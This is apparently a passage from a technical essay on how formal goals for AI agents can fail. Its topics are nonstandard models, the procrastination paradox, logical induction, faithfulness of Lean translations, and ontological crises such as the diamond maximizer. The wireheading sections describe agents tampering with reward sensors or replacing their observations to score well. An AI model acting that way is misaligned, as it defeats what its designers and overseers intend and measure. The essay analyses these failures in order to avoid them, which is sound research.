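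Demski suggests judging the AI's estimates by the person's own standards of accuracy. People often trust an expert's judgment more than their own. For example, someone might accept an excellent psychiatrist's view of how depressed they are, even if they couldn't understand the psychiatrist's theory of depression. Similarly, an AI could use concepts that people don't share, as long as they have good reason to believe that its estimates track what they care about. Its estimates are meant to match the truth, because an AI that only had to match people's opinions would have an incentive to mislead them.

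Hidden variables such as depression may not objectively exist, so Demski thinks that what counts as a more accurate estimate of them is partly up to people. This is close to Putnam's internal realism, in which the use of a word determines what it refers to. Demski's view gives a language model or a robot a better target than a bare symbol. But the phrase "what this person would count as accurate" also has to refer to the right thing, and the person may trust a system they shouldn't.

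### Goals about percepts alone

A designer can avoid the question of what "diamond" refers to by leaving diamonds out of the goal. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI has a goal of this kind. As Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), AIXI sends out an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. It has a probability distribution over all computable environments and chooses actions that lead to a high expected reward. The designer does not need a theory of reference to connect the goal with these rewards, because they are numbers that the agent's program reads directly from an input channel.

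This does not help with the infinite part of the button goal. Suppose a sensor sends a signal whenever somebody presses the button, and the goal is to receive the signal at some time. The goal no longer requires a definition of "press", but no finite period without a signal is enough to rule out a later one. The utility function is still uncomputable, and "at some time" is still open to a nonstandard reading.

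For most purposes, a more serious problem is that people rarely care about percepts for their own sake. If an agent gets a reward whenever its camera shows a diamond, a photograph of a diamond held up to the camera earns the same reward as a real one. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem, called wireheading, in which an agent that learns from rewards has an incentive to bypass the reward sensor and give itself the maximum reward. Their alternative treats the reward as evidence about a utility function and restricts the agent's actions so that it gains nothing by tampering. The designer then has to say what the reward is evidence about, other than the reward itself.

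In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard discusses the delusion box, a more general version of the problem in which a device lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. He argues that agents can avoid the box if their utility functions apply to their world-models and not directly to their observations. He compares this with his own reasons for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. He can predict that as an addict he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about now.

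Like AIXI's designer, Demski starts from the agent's point of view and does not assume a complete description of the universe. But an event can concern something the agent never observes. In Christiano and colleagues' vault, a goal about percepts gives a perfect picture of the diamond the same score as the diamond itself. A goal about events can give them different scores, as long as the agent has a concept that distinguishes the two. An agent whose world-model contains only predicted camera images has no such concept.

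## Whether unintended models change what an agent does

An agent that works from axioms acts on what it can prove, or on the probabilities it gives to statements it can't prove, without inspecting the axioms' models. An unintended model can therefore change the agent's behaviour only through those proofs or probabilities. How it does so depends partly on the logical form of the goal.

### Goals sorted by logical form

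Suppose the axioms include PA and settle what happens at each ordinary tick, as they do when the situation is a computer program that can be run step by step. Models can then differ only in what happens after all the ordinary ticks.

| Form of the goal | Example | If true in the intended structure | If false in the intended structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by a finite run | A press before tick 1,000 | True in every model | False in every model |
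| At some time | A press at some tick | True in every model | May be true in other models |
| At every time | No press at any tick | May be false in other models | False in every model |
| Both | After every tick, a later press | May be false in other models | May be true in other models |

A press at an ordinary tick occurs in every model, just as a machine that halts at an ordinary step halts in every model. An "at some time" goal can therefore differ between models only when no press happens at an ordinary tick and a nonstandard model contains a later one. An "at every time" goal can differ only when it holds at all ordinary ticks and fails at a later one. A goal that presses go on forever can differ in either direction. Suppose a program presses the button at every tick until M, the machine that searches for contradictions in PA, halts. The presses go on forever in the intended structure,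 but they stop in a model where M halts. A program that starts pressing only when M halts never presses in the intended structure, but its presses go on forever in a model where M halts.

If the axioms are true of the intended structure, so is everything they prove. Nonstandard models therefore can't lead an agent with true axioms to a false conclusion, but they can leave it without a proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, an agent without a proof takes its default action, so how well it does on goals that the axioms leave unsettled depends heavily on how good that default is.

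Axioms that are merely consistent give less protection. If they prove an "at every time" goal, the goal does hold, because PA could verify any failure at an ordinary tick, which would make the axioms inconsistent. But they can prove that an "at some time" goal is met when it never is. For example, PA with the added axiom "M halts" is consistent and proves that M halts at some step, although M never does.

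### Leaving the button to a successor

An axiom that looks much more reasonable than "M halts" can do similar damage to an agent's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares show this with their button goal, which leads to the procrastination paradox. At each tick the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next tick it will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every later tick, so nobody ever presses the button.

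The reasoning depends on the agent trusting its own later arguments. A formal version needs an axiom that everything the later agent proves is true. A consistent theory can't have this axiom about itself, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

A designer might try to avoid this by giving each successor a different theory. Suppose T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on all extend PA, and each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that all of these theories then have only nonstandard models. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the result in 2013.

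The proof idea uses a row of agents, each with its own theory Tₙ. Agent n leaves the button alone if Tₙ proves "some agent after n presses the button", and otherwise presses it. (These agents are idealized, since no program can always tell when a proof doesn't exist.) Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences lets arithmetic express this rule if a program can list the theories.

1. Reason in Tₙ about agent n + 1, which either presses the button or leaves it alone.
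2. If it presses, then some agent after n presses.
3. If it leaves the button alone, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so some agent after n + 1 does press, and that agent also comes after n.
4. Tₙ therefore proves "some agent after n presses the button", so agent n leaves it alone.
5. The same argument applies to every n, so no agent ever presses, and every theory in the series has proved something false.

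A theory that proves a false statement about the ordinary numbers can't have them as a model. In every model of these theories, some agent presses the button, but that agent's number is nonstandard. Each theory also proves, for each ordinary agent separately, that the agent doesn't press the button, because PA can check the proof the agent relied on. These theories require a press after all the ordinary ticks, which the earlier axioms for the button only allowed. Even if Field is right that no real event can happen at a nonstandard time, the agents would still find the same proofs and keep waiting.

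The agents might never notice anything wrong. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a series of this kind whose theories are all consistent, so further proofs would never produce a contradiction.

Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, finds a related limit for single theories. A theory is untrue if it contains axioms asserting its own truth, identifies the program that lists its theorems, and includes some mild further axioms. Alexander also constructs families of true theories that refer to themselves and one another and barely avoid this combination.

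### The paradox without proofs

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically remove the problem. Paul Christiano and others designed a probabilistic logic, partly to let a system trust its own reasoning, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it leads to procrastination in almost the same form.

Reflective oracles lead to it too. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may give either answer. This freedom prevents the contradictions that would arise if a program could use the oracle to predict its own output and then output the opposite.

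Suppose each agent in an infinite sequence asks the oracle whether it is certain that some later agent will press the button. If the probability of a later press is below 1, the oracle must answer no, and the agent presses. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle may answer yes, and the agent may leave the button alone. Let Bᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i presses, and otherwise outputs whatever Bᵢ₊₁ outputs.

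If Bᵢ had a probability below 1 of outputting 1, so would Bᵢ₊₁, because any press after agent i is also a press by agent i or a later agent. Agent i would then have to press, which would raise the probability for Bᵢ to 1 and contradict the assumption. Consistency therefore requires a probability of 1 for every Bᵢ, but the oracle can assign that probability even if no agent ever presses the button.

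No nonstandard number appears in this version. Each program passes the question to the next one in an endless row, so no program has to answer it by finding a press.

### How to get the button pressed

An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the paradox because ZFC doesn't prove its own soundness. Fallenstein and Soares make pressing the default action, so the agent waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. Its argument for waiting fails at the step where it trusts its later self, so it presses.

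The same lack of trust prevents the agent from approving a harmless replacement that also reasons in ZFC. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after Martin Löb's theorem that if a theory proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ", it also proves φ. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and conclude that a good solution to either problem must not bring back the other.

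#### Deadlines and countdowns

If the button goal has a deadline, the last agent before the deadline must press the button because it has no successor to rely on. Earlier agents can work this out and leave the button to the last one, so it may not be pressed until the last possible tick. That still achieves the goal, but an author who worried that the button might break before then should have asked for an early press.

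Without a fixed deadline, it is enough for the order of successors to be well-founded, which means that no chain of handovers can go on forever. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with the soundness of Tₙ added as axioms. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. These theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a certain kind of very large set. But an agent that starts with T₇ can replace itself only seven times, and starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

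#### Discounting

An author can instead make later presses worth less. If a press at tick t is worth 1/2ᵗ, pressing at tick 0 is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2. The agent then has a reason to press immediately, as does an agent with a reflective oracle. A press at a nonstandard tick would be worth less than every positive ordinary fraction.

Discounting also changes the logical form of what the agent has to prove. Let γₜ be the weight of tick t, with all the weights adding up to a finite total. Let u(t) and d(t), both between 0 and 1, be the expected utility at tick t from the proposed action and from the default. Fallenstein and Soares show that the proposed action is at least as good overall exactly when, for all ordinary numbers T and T′,

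Σₜ≤T γₜu(t) + Σₜ>T γₜ ≥ Σₜ≤T′ γₜd(t).

The left side counts maximum utility for the proposed action at every tick after T. So the inequality fails only if, at some finite tick, the action has fallen so far behind that even maximum utility from then on couldn't make up the difference. If a program can calculate the utilities, the weights and their total, a finite calculation will reveal any failure. "This action is at least as good" then has the "at every time" form, even if the original goal was about something happening at some time.

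But discounting may change a goal in ways its author doesn't want. *Evaluating the Infinite* objects that workarounds such as bounded utility and a preference for earlier times change how we rank alternatives even in finite cases. With the weights above, helping one person now counts for more than helping three people two ticks later. After some date, the survival of civilization also adds almost nothing to the total, which many people would find unacceptable. The paper instead recommends comparing infinite amounts of value using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite ones. The hyperreals are a nonstandard model of the real numbers, used here on purpose.

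#### Trust in consistency alone

Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories that avoids the procrastination theorem because each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. Each Tₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

If n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can prove or disprove that n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA can't prove that no n codes such a proof, because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent.

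The theories themselves are not obviously consistent, but there is a proof. It works in ZFC and starts by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ has a false "if" part, so it adds nothing, and Tₙ proves only what PA proves. The theory before it then amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent", and the one before that adds that this theory is consistent too. ZFC proves that all the theories in this finite chain are consistent, so T₀ would be consistent.

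ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would also prove that T₀ is inconsistent, since a derivation of a contradiction can be checked, and so ZFC would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and the later theories are too. All the extra axioms are then true, so the whole series is sound.

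For the reason given earlier, an agent can trust its successor about "at every time" goals if it can prove that the successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world". The agent must be able to check by a bounded computation whether the world has survived up to any given time, which is possible if the world is computable. It can then hand over to a successor, which can hand over to another, without limit. The theories get weaker, since Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't. But a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of its strength, can fall only finitely many times along the sequence, so it eventually stays the same.

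With this series, the agents in the row can't use the argument above to justify leaving the button to one another, because "some later agent presses" is not an "at every time" statement. If an agent found some other proof that a later agent presses, the proof would be correct, because the theories are sound. Fallenstein's series therefore seems better suited to goals about preventing something than to goals about eventually achieving something, unless the goal includes a deadline or discounting.

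### What logical induction guarantees

Logical induction, on which Demski hopes to base a theory of agents that value events, behaves differently from proof search. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that gives each sentence a probability every day while a slower process proves theorems. Each probability works like the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The program sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can have unlimited possible winnings while risking only a limited amount.

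This guarantees that the program learns not to expect the machine M to halt soon. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the program assigns on day n to M halting within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n increases. But the probability it assigns to M ever halting does not approach 0.

One trading strategy shows why. A trader starts with a dollar and spends 50 cents on a share in "M halts" when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. PA never refutes "M halts", so in some models all the shares would pay out, and the trader's possible winnings would be unlimited. The prices are set to prevent this, so the probability that M halts stays above 0 in the limit. The same reasoning shows that the probability that M never halts also stays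 above 0.

Unintended models can therefore change what an agent does if it chooses by these probabilities. Suppose it must choose between a certain payment of 1 and a bet that pays 100 if M ever halts. The intended value of the bet is 0. If the limiting probability that M halts is above 1/100, the agent will eventually always prefer the bet, even though it is nearly certain that M won't halt within any number of steps it can compute. The theory doesn't guarantee that the probability is below 1/100. A proof-based agent that takes the certain payment by default would still take it, because it couldn't prove that the bet was at least as good.

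*Logical Induction* treats this openness as useful. One can later add any sentence consistent with the axioms, and the adjusted probabilities still satisfy the definition of logical induction. An author who is sure that PA is consistent could add "M never halts", which would remove the problem for M. But the same problem would arise for a machine that searches for contradictions in the enlarged set of axioms.

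A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs in a limited way. Its present expectation of a quantity comes to match its expectation of what it will later expect. This trust avoids contradiction because it excludes paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true only if the inductor will give it a probability below one half. Neither result shows that an agent built on logical induction would press the button, because the theorems are about beliefs rather than actions and set no limit on how long the beliefs take to become accurate.

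### A goal that cites the universal algorithm

Woodin's universal algorithm prints nothing in the intended structure but can print any finite list of numbers in other models of PA. One can use it to write goals that vary between models about as much as possible. Each batch it prints needs a proof from a smaller portion of the axioms than the one before, but a countdown from a nonstandard number can last more than any ordinary number of steps, so the portions can keep shrinking for long enough to print any list.

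Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat proved that Woodin's original program prints something in exactly those models where the axioms are inconsistent. For PA, these are the models in which M halts. Adding "M never halts" as an axiom would therefore ensure that this program prints nothing. But Woodin's theorem applies to every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list, so the stronger axioms have their own universal algorithm.

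*The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* separates two ways in which such statements can vary:

- "7 is on the list" is false in the intended structure. One can always make it true by moving to a suitable larger model, and after that it stays true in every model larger still. Hamkins calls statements like this buttons, since nobody can unpress them.
- "The last number on the list is odd" needs both "some" and "every", because some step prints an odd number and every later step prints nothing. From any model, one can move to a larger one where the statement is true, or to another where it is false. Hamkins calls statements like this switches.

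The last number on the list can also serve as the code number of a formula, and the goal can be to produce things that satisfy that formula. Hamkins proves that, for every model and every arithmetical formula of the same "some, then every" form, there is a larger model in which that formula and the one stating the goal apply to exactly the same numbers. The same text can therefore agree with any goal of that form, depending on the model. In the intended structure the program prints no formula, so nothing satisfies the goal.

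Moving to set theory doesn't avoid the problem. *The universal finite set* (Hamkins and Woodin, 2017) gives a definition in the language of set theory that behaves similarly. It defines the empty set in every transitive model of ZFC, but any countable model of ZFC can be extended to one where it defines any chosen larger finite set.

What an agent does with such a goal depends on its design. Suppose it can take either 5 or the last number on the list, counted as 0 if the list is empty. A proof-based agent with true axioms can't prove that the last number is at least 5, nor that it is at most 5, so it can't justify switching from its default choice. It gets 5 if its default is to take the 5, but 0 if its default is to take the last number.

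An agent that uses a logical inductor has a bigger problem. PA allows any number to be the last on the list, so each one keeps a positive probability in the limit. *Logical Induction* also shows that this probability can't be much smaller than the length of the claim's shortest description would suggest. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so the products of such numbers and their probabilities grow without limit. By the usual calculation, the agent's expected payment from the program would be infinite, though in the intended structure the program pays nothing. An upper limit on utility would prevent the infinite total, but the agent might still prefer the program's output to the 5.

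An author is unlikely to write the universal algorithm into a goal by accident. The milder problem with M is more likely to come up, because a goal may depend on whether some search ever succeeds. If the axioms don't settle that question, the author can usually replace "ever" with a time limit.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

When the goal is to prove a particular theorem from true axioms, nonstandard models do no harm, because a theorem holds in every model of its axioms, including the intended one. Mathematicians now often use proof assistants such as Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, and in practice problems come from such mismatches.

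Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems produce formal translations that compile but are wrong. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks on algebra, analysis and topology into Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if it compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their own system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and respond to error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but didn't pass, and a majority judged 54 of them to be wrong, or 23.8% of all the statements.

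One of the statements was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions of the translation but doesn't contain the identity. One reviewer and one of the language models still gave this translation full marks.

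Another statement included a condition on every loop in a certain region. The translation introduced the loop but never used it, so the condition was always true.

In both examples the translation is wrong about ordinary matrices and ordinary loops, so excluding nonstandard models would not help. Compared with no feedback, error messages from Lean raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average, but 22.1 of those points were translations that failed the test of faithfulness.

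Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. Their translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 translations in total. Two other AI systems, one based on Opus 5.5, reviewed those rejections. They found real errors in only 4 and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

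A wrong translation is easier to catch in a theorem than in a goal. If the mistake makes a theorem false, as in the matrix example, proof attempts will fail and someone may investigate. An agent with a badly translated goal will just pursue it. If the definition of a press mentioned the button but never used it, the goal would still compile, and the agent could immediately prove that it had succeeded.

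## Whether a goal survives a change in the agent's world-model

Even a faithful definition can fail later, when the agent learns something that the definition's author did not foresee. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new world-model has no clearly defined atoms and may not include atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan for its goal until it works out what the goal means in the new terms.

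### The diamond maximizer

The usual test case is the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, researchers chose this goal because it seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to explain human values to the agent. The agent has unlimited computing power, a processor that nothing in the world can disturb, and no similar rivals.

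Writing such an agent's program is still an open problem, for two reasons. First, the programmer may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something more basic. Second, even a programmer who knew all of physics might not know how the agent's world-model represents a carbon atom.

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, has the second problem in its purest form. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs predicted observations and rewards. We know what the outputs mean because they have to match the data from AIXI's camera, but we know nothing about the program's inner workings. The program may contain a map of every atom in some unknown format, or it may simulate a universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and decides to predict AIXI's observations.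 In the second case, to get a diamond count we would have to decode the civilization's thoughts, find its concept of diamond, and hope that it had already counted the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings. No general rule could do this for every program that predicts well.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

The author could avoid this difficulty by fixing the format of the world-model in advance. Suppose the author knows chemistry but not nuclear physics, and builds an agent whose world-model is a list of atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure the amount of diamond, the agent counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

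Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. It works as follows:

1. It considers only universes that consist of classical, indivisible atoms, and gives each a probability.
2. A fixed rule translates the simulated light that falls on its camera in each universe into predicted camera data.
3. It raises the probability of universes that predict the real data well and lowers the others.
4. For each possible action, it averages the resulting amount of diamond over all these universes, and it takes the action with the highest average.

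Suppose some set of classical rules, perhaps contrived, reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far. Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. No simple universe of indivisible atoms behaves like this, but such a universe can contain a computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The simplest remaining hypothesis is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating our world.

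AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, in the universe that contains the computer. It doesn't care how much diamond there is in our world, which it takes to be data in the computer's memory. Arbital says it is not obvious how such an agent would behave, but there is little reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

An agent that believed in quarks but didn't care about anything that consists of them would behave in the same way. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to universes with quarks, where its utility is always some constant c, and 0.001 to atomic universes. The expected utility of an action is then

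0.999 × c + 0.001 × (expected diamond in the atomic universes).

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second term affects which action is chosen, however small its weight. AIXI-atomic gives the quark universes a probability of 0, which leads to the same choices.

Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics, so they would not make this particular mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A real agent would probably also change its world-model long before it discovered any new physics. It might think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. At any of these levels, it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

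### Carbon-14 and other new distinctions

A person who wants diamonds and learns about nuclei simply concludes that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

Such a formula would have to settle cases that the old world-model did not distinguish. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 atoms have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bonds, so a crystal of it would be a diamond by the original definition if it counts as carbon. An author who had never heard of neutrons can't have decided whether it does. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who values whole people learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts will include or exclude chimpanzees, so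 choosing a new definition means answering a moral question.

The most conservative way to carry a goal into a new world-model is to compute the old quantities from the new ones and value them as before. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formalizes this idea as a linear ontology translation, a rule that recovers each old feature as a fixed weighted sum of new ones. For example, the old number of carbon atoms is the number of carbon-12 atoms plus the number of carbon-14 atoms (ignoring carbon's other isotopes). If the agent applies its old utility function to this sum, it values a carbon-14 diamond as much as any other.

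An agent could also change its mind about what it values when it notices a new distinction. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study this in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, where an event's value is an average of the values of the finer events it contains. They require the value an agent now assigns to an event to equal the value the agent expects to assign to that event after drawing finer distinctions.

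Suppose the agent values a diamond at 10 and then learns that nine in ten of the diamonds it makes will be carbon-12 and one in ten carbon-14. Values of 10 for both kinds satisfy the requirement, because the average value of a diamond is still 10. So do values of 11 for carbon-12 and 1 for carbon-14 (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10), and values of 5 for carbon-12 and 55 for carbon-14 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10).

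London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. An agent that ends up valuing carbon-12 diamonds at 11 and other diamonds at 1 can make only carbon-12 diamonds and get 11 where it had expected 10. The theorem doesn't explain where the new values come from. People can reflect on what they wanted from diamonds, but an agent whose whole goal is a formula for counting carbon atoms may have nothing else to consult.

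Sometimes an agent learns about new effects of its actions without having to redefine anything. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for deciding which parts of a utility function to keep when this happens. The rule is that once the agent has taken the direct effects of something into account, the value the thing itself adds should not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes. In one example, an antibiotic's direct effects are symptom relief and an adverse reaction. If we already know whether a patient has the reaction, a risk factor for it makes no further difference to how good it is to give the drug.

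The rule splits a utility function into separate terms. Suppose running a furnace produces diamonds, and the agent's utility is

u(diamonds) + u(furnace | diamonds),

where the second term is whatever value running the furnace adds once we have counted the diamonds. The agent then learns that the furnace also produces smoke. Its utility becomes

u(diamonds) + u(smoke) + u(furnace | diamonds, smoke).

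The diamond term stays the same, and only the furnace term needs revising. Someone still has to supply a value for smoke. The rule also assumes that the agent hasn't left out any joint effect of smoke and diamonds, such as stains that lower the diamonds' value.

In all these examples, we already know how the new terms relate to the old ones. An agent that moves from classical atoms to quantum fields has to find that relation first.

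### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers. But it has to know who they are, and if its goal defines programmers as certain arrangements of classical atoms, it will lose track of them when it loses track of diamonds. The goal could instead define them as whoever sends messages through a particular webcam. The agent would then obey anyone who took control of that webcam, and could not switch to a new webcam.

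A commenter on Arbital's page objects that this problem arises only because the author wrote the definition by hand. If the agent learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, it could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about who the programmers are would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter says Nick Bostrom independently had the same response.

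This seems right as a criticism of AIXI-atomic, which nobody proposes to build. But it makes the agent's goal depend on the learning method, and learning methods have ambiguities of their own. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the same training answers fit both a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge and one that answers as a deceived observer would.

Arbital suggests a compromise in which the author restricts the agent to world-models written in a language people can read. The language must be rich enough to describe any world the agent might be in, and its world-models must have recognizable parts, such as objects, causes and categories. The author can then write a program that searches for carbon by its structure. For example, it might look for things with six parts of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, that form bonds with four similar things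 in a tetrahedron. It could also look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but this brings the difficulties of pointing at causes. The agent would repeat the search whenever its world-model changed, and would ask about ambiguous matches instead of averaging over them. The plan fails if the best world-model in this language simulates another program that makes the actual predictions, because the search would then have to look inside that program.

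### A map from the new world-model to the old one

De Blanc's method compares the two world-models as wholes, so it needs no description of diamonds. It applies to world-models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves probabilistically to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The old world-model, O₀, has a matrix T₀ˣ for each action x, which gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a single matrix A₀, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The new world-model, O₁, has corresponding matrices T₁ˣ and A₁.

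The aim is to find a stochastic map φ from O₁ to O₀, which assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility under that distribution. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two world-models, not on their states' labels. φ should be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic, and close to one if they are nearly isomorphic.

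A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from the old states to the new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps let us use either world-model to predict what happens in the other. To predict what action x does in O₁, we translate the current state into O₀, apply x there, and translate the result back. This gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ.

De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is 0 if the two agree, and infinite if q gives no chance to something that p allows. D adds up these divergences over all the columns of a matrix. The program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

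Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, but its text describes the version given here.)

#### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

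Most people would say the agent should still go to the right-hand end. De Blanc grants that there may be a weak case for the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It sometimes got stuck, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. In that result, φ sends the two cells at each end of the new corridor to their obvious counterparts. It sends the middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. The resulting utilities are 1 for the right end and 0 for the other four cells, as most people would expect.

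The fit can't be perfect, because it takes four moves to cross the new corridor and three to cross the old one. For example, moving right from the new middle cell takes the agent to new cell 4. If the agent uses the old world-model to predict this move, it gets a probability of 0.14 for new cell 3, 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.50 for cell 5. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other world-model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. That error doesn't matter here, because the goal concerns one of the ends.

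#### The mirror image

A corridor looks the same when reversed, so a method that depended only on the structure of the states could not tell the right end from the left. De Blanc's method can tell them apart because the sensor readings and actions keep the same labels in both world-models. We can check this by reversing the order of the old cells in φ.

| New cell | De Blanc's map | Utility | Mirror-image map | Utility |
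|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | old 1 | 0 | old 4 | 1 |
| 2 | old 2 | 0 | old 3 | 0 |
| 3 | old 2 or old 3 | 0 | old 3 or old 2 | 0 |
| 4 | old 3 | 0 | old 2 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | old 4 | 1 | old 1 | 0 |

With the mirror-image map, the agent would go to the left end. But the map matches new cell 1, where the sensor always reads "left end", to old cell 4, where it always reads "right end". The translated prediction therefore gives the true reading a probability of 0. The divergence is 1 × log(1/0), which is infinite, so the method rejects the map.

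The action labels would break the symmetry even if the sensor reported only "end" or "not an end". Moving left from the middle cell takes the agent to new cell 2. The mirror-image map still predicts cells 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.14, 0.36 and 0.50, and gives cell 2 a probability of 0 to three decimal places.

Now suppose that the labels are not fixed, and the method may pair "left" in one world-model with "right" in the other, for both actions and readings. Let R be the operation that reverses the four old cells. The mirror-image map is Rφ, and φ⁻¹R goes the other way. A move to the right in a reversed corridor is a move to the left, so RT₀ᴿR = T₀ᴸ. The new pairing compares T₁ᴸ with

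(φ⁻¹R) T₀ᴿ (Rφ) = φ⁻¹T₀ᴸφ,

which is exactly what the original map compared it with. The same happens to every other term in the sum, so the two maps fit equally well, and nothing but chance decides which end of the corridor the agent goes to.

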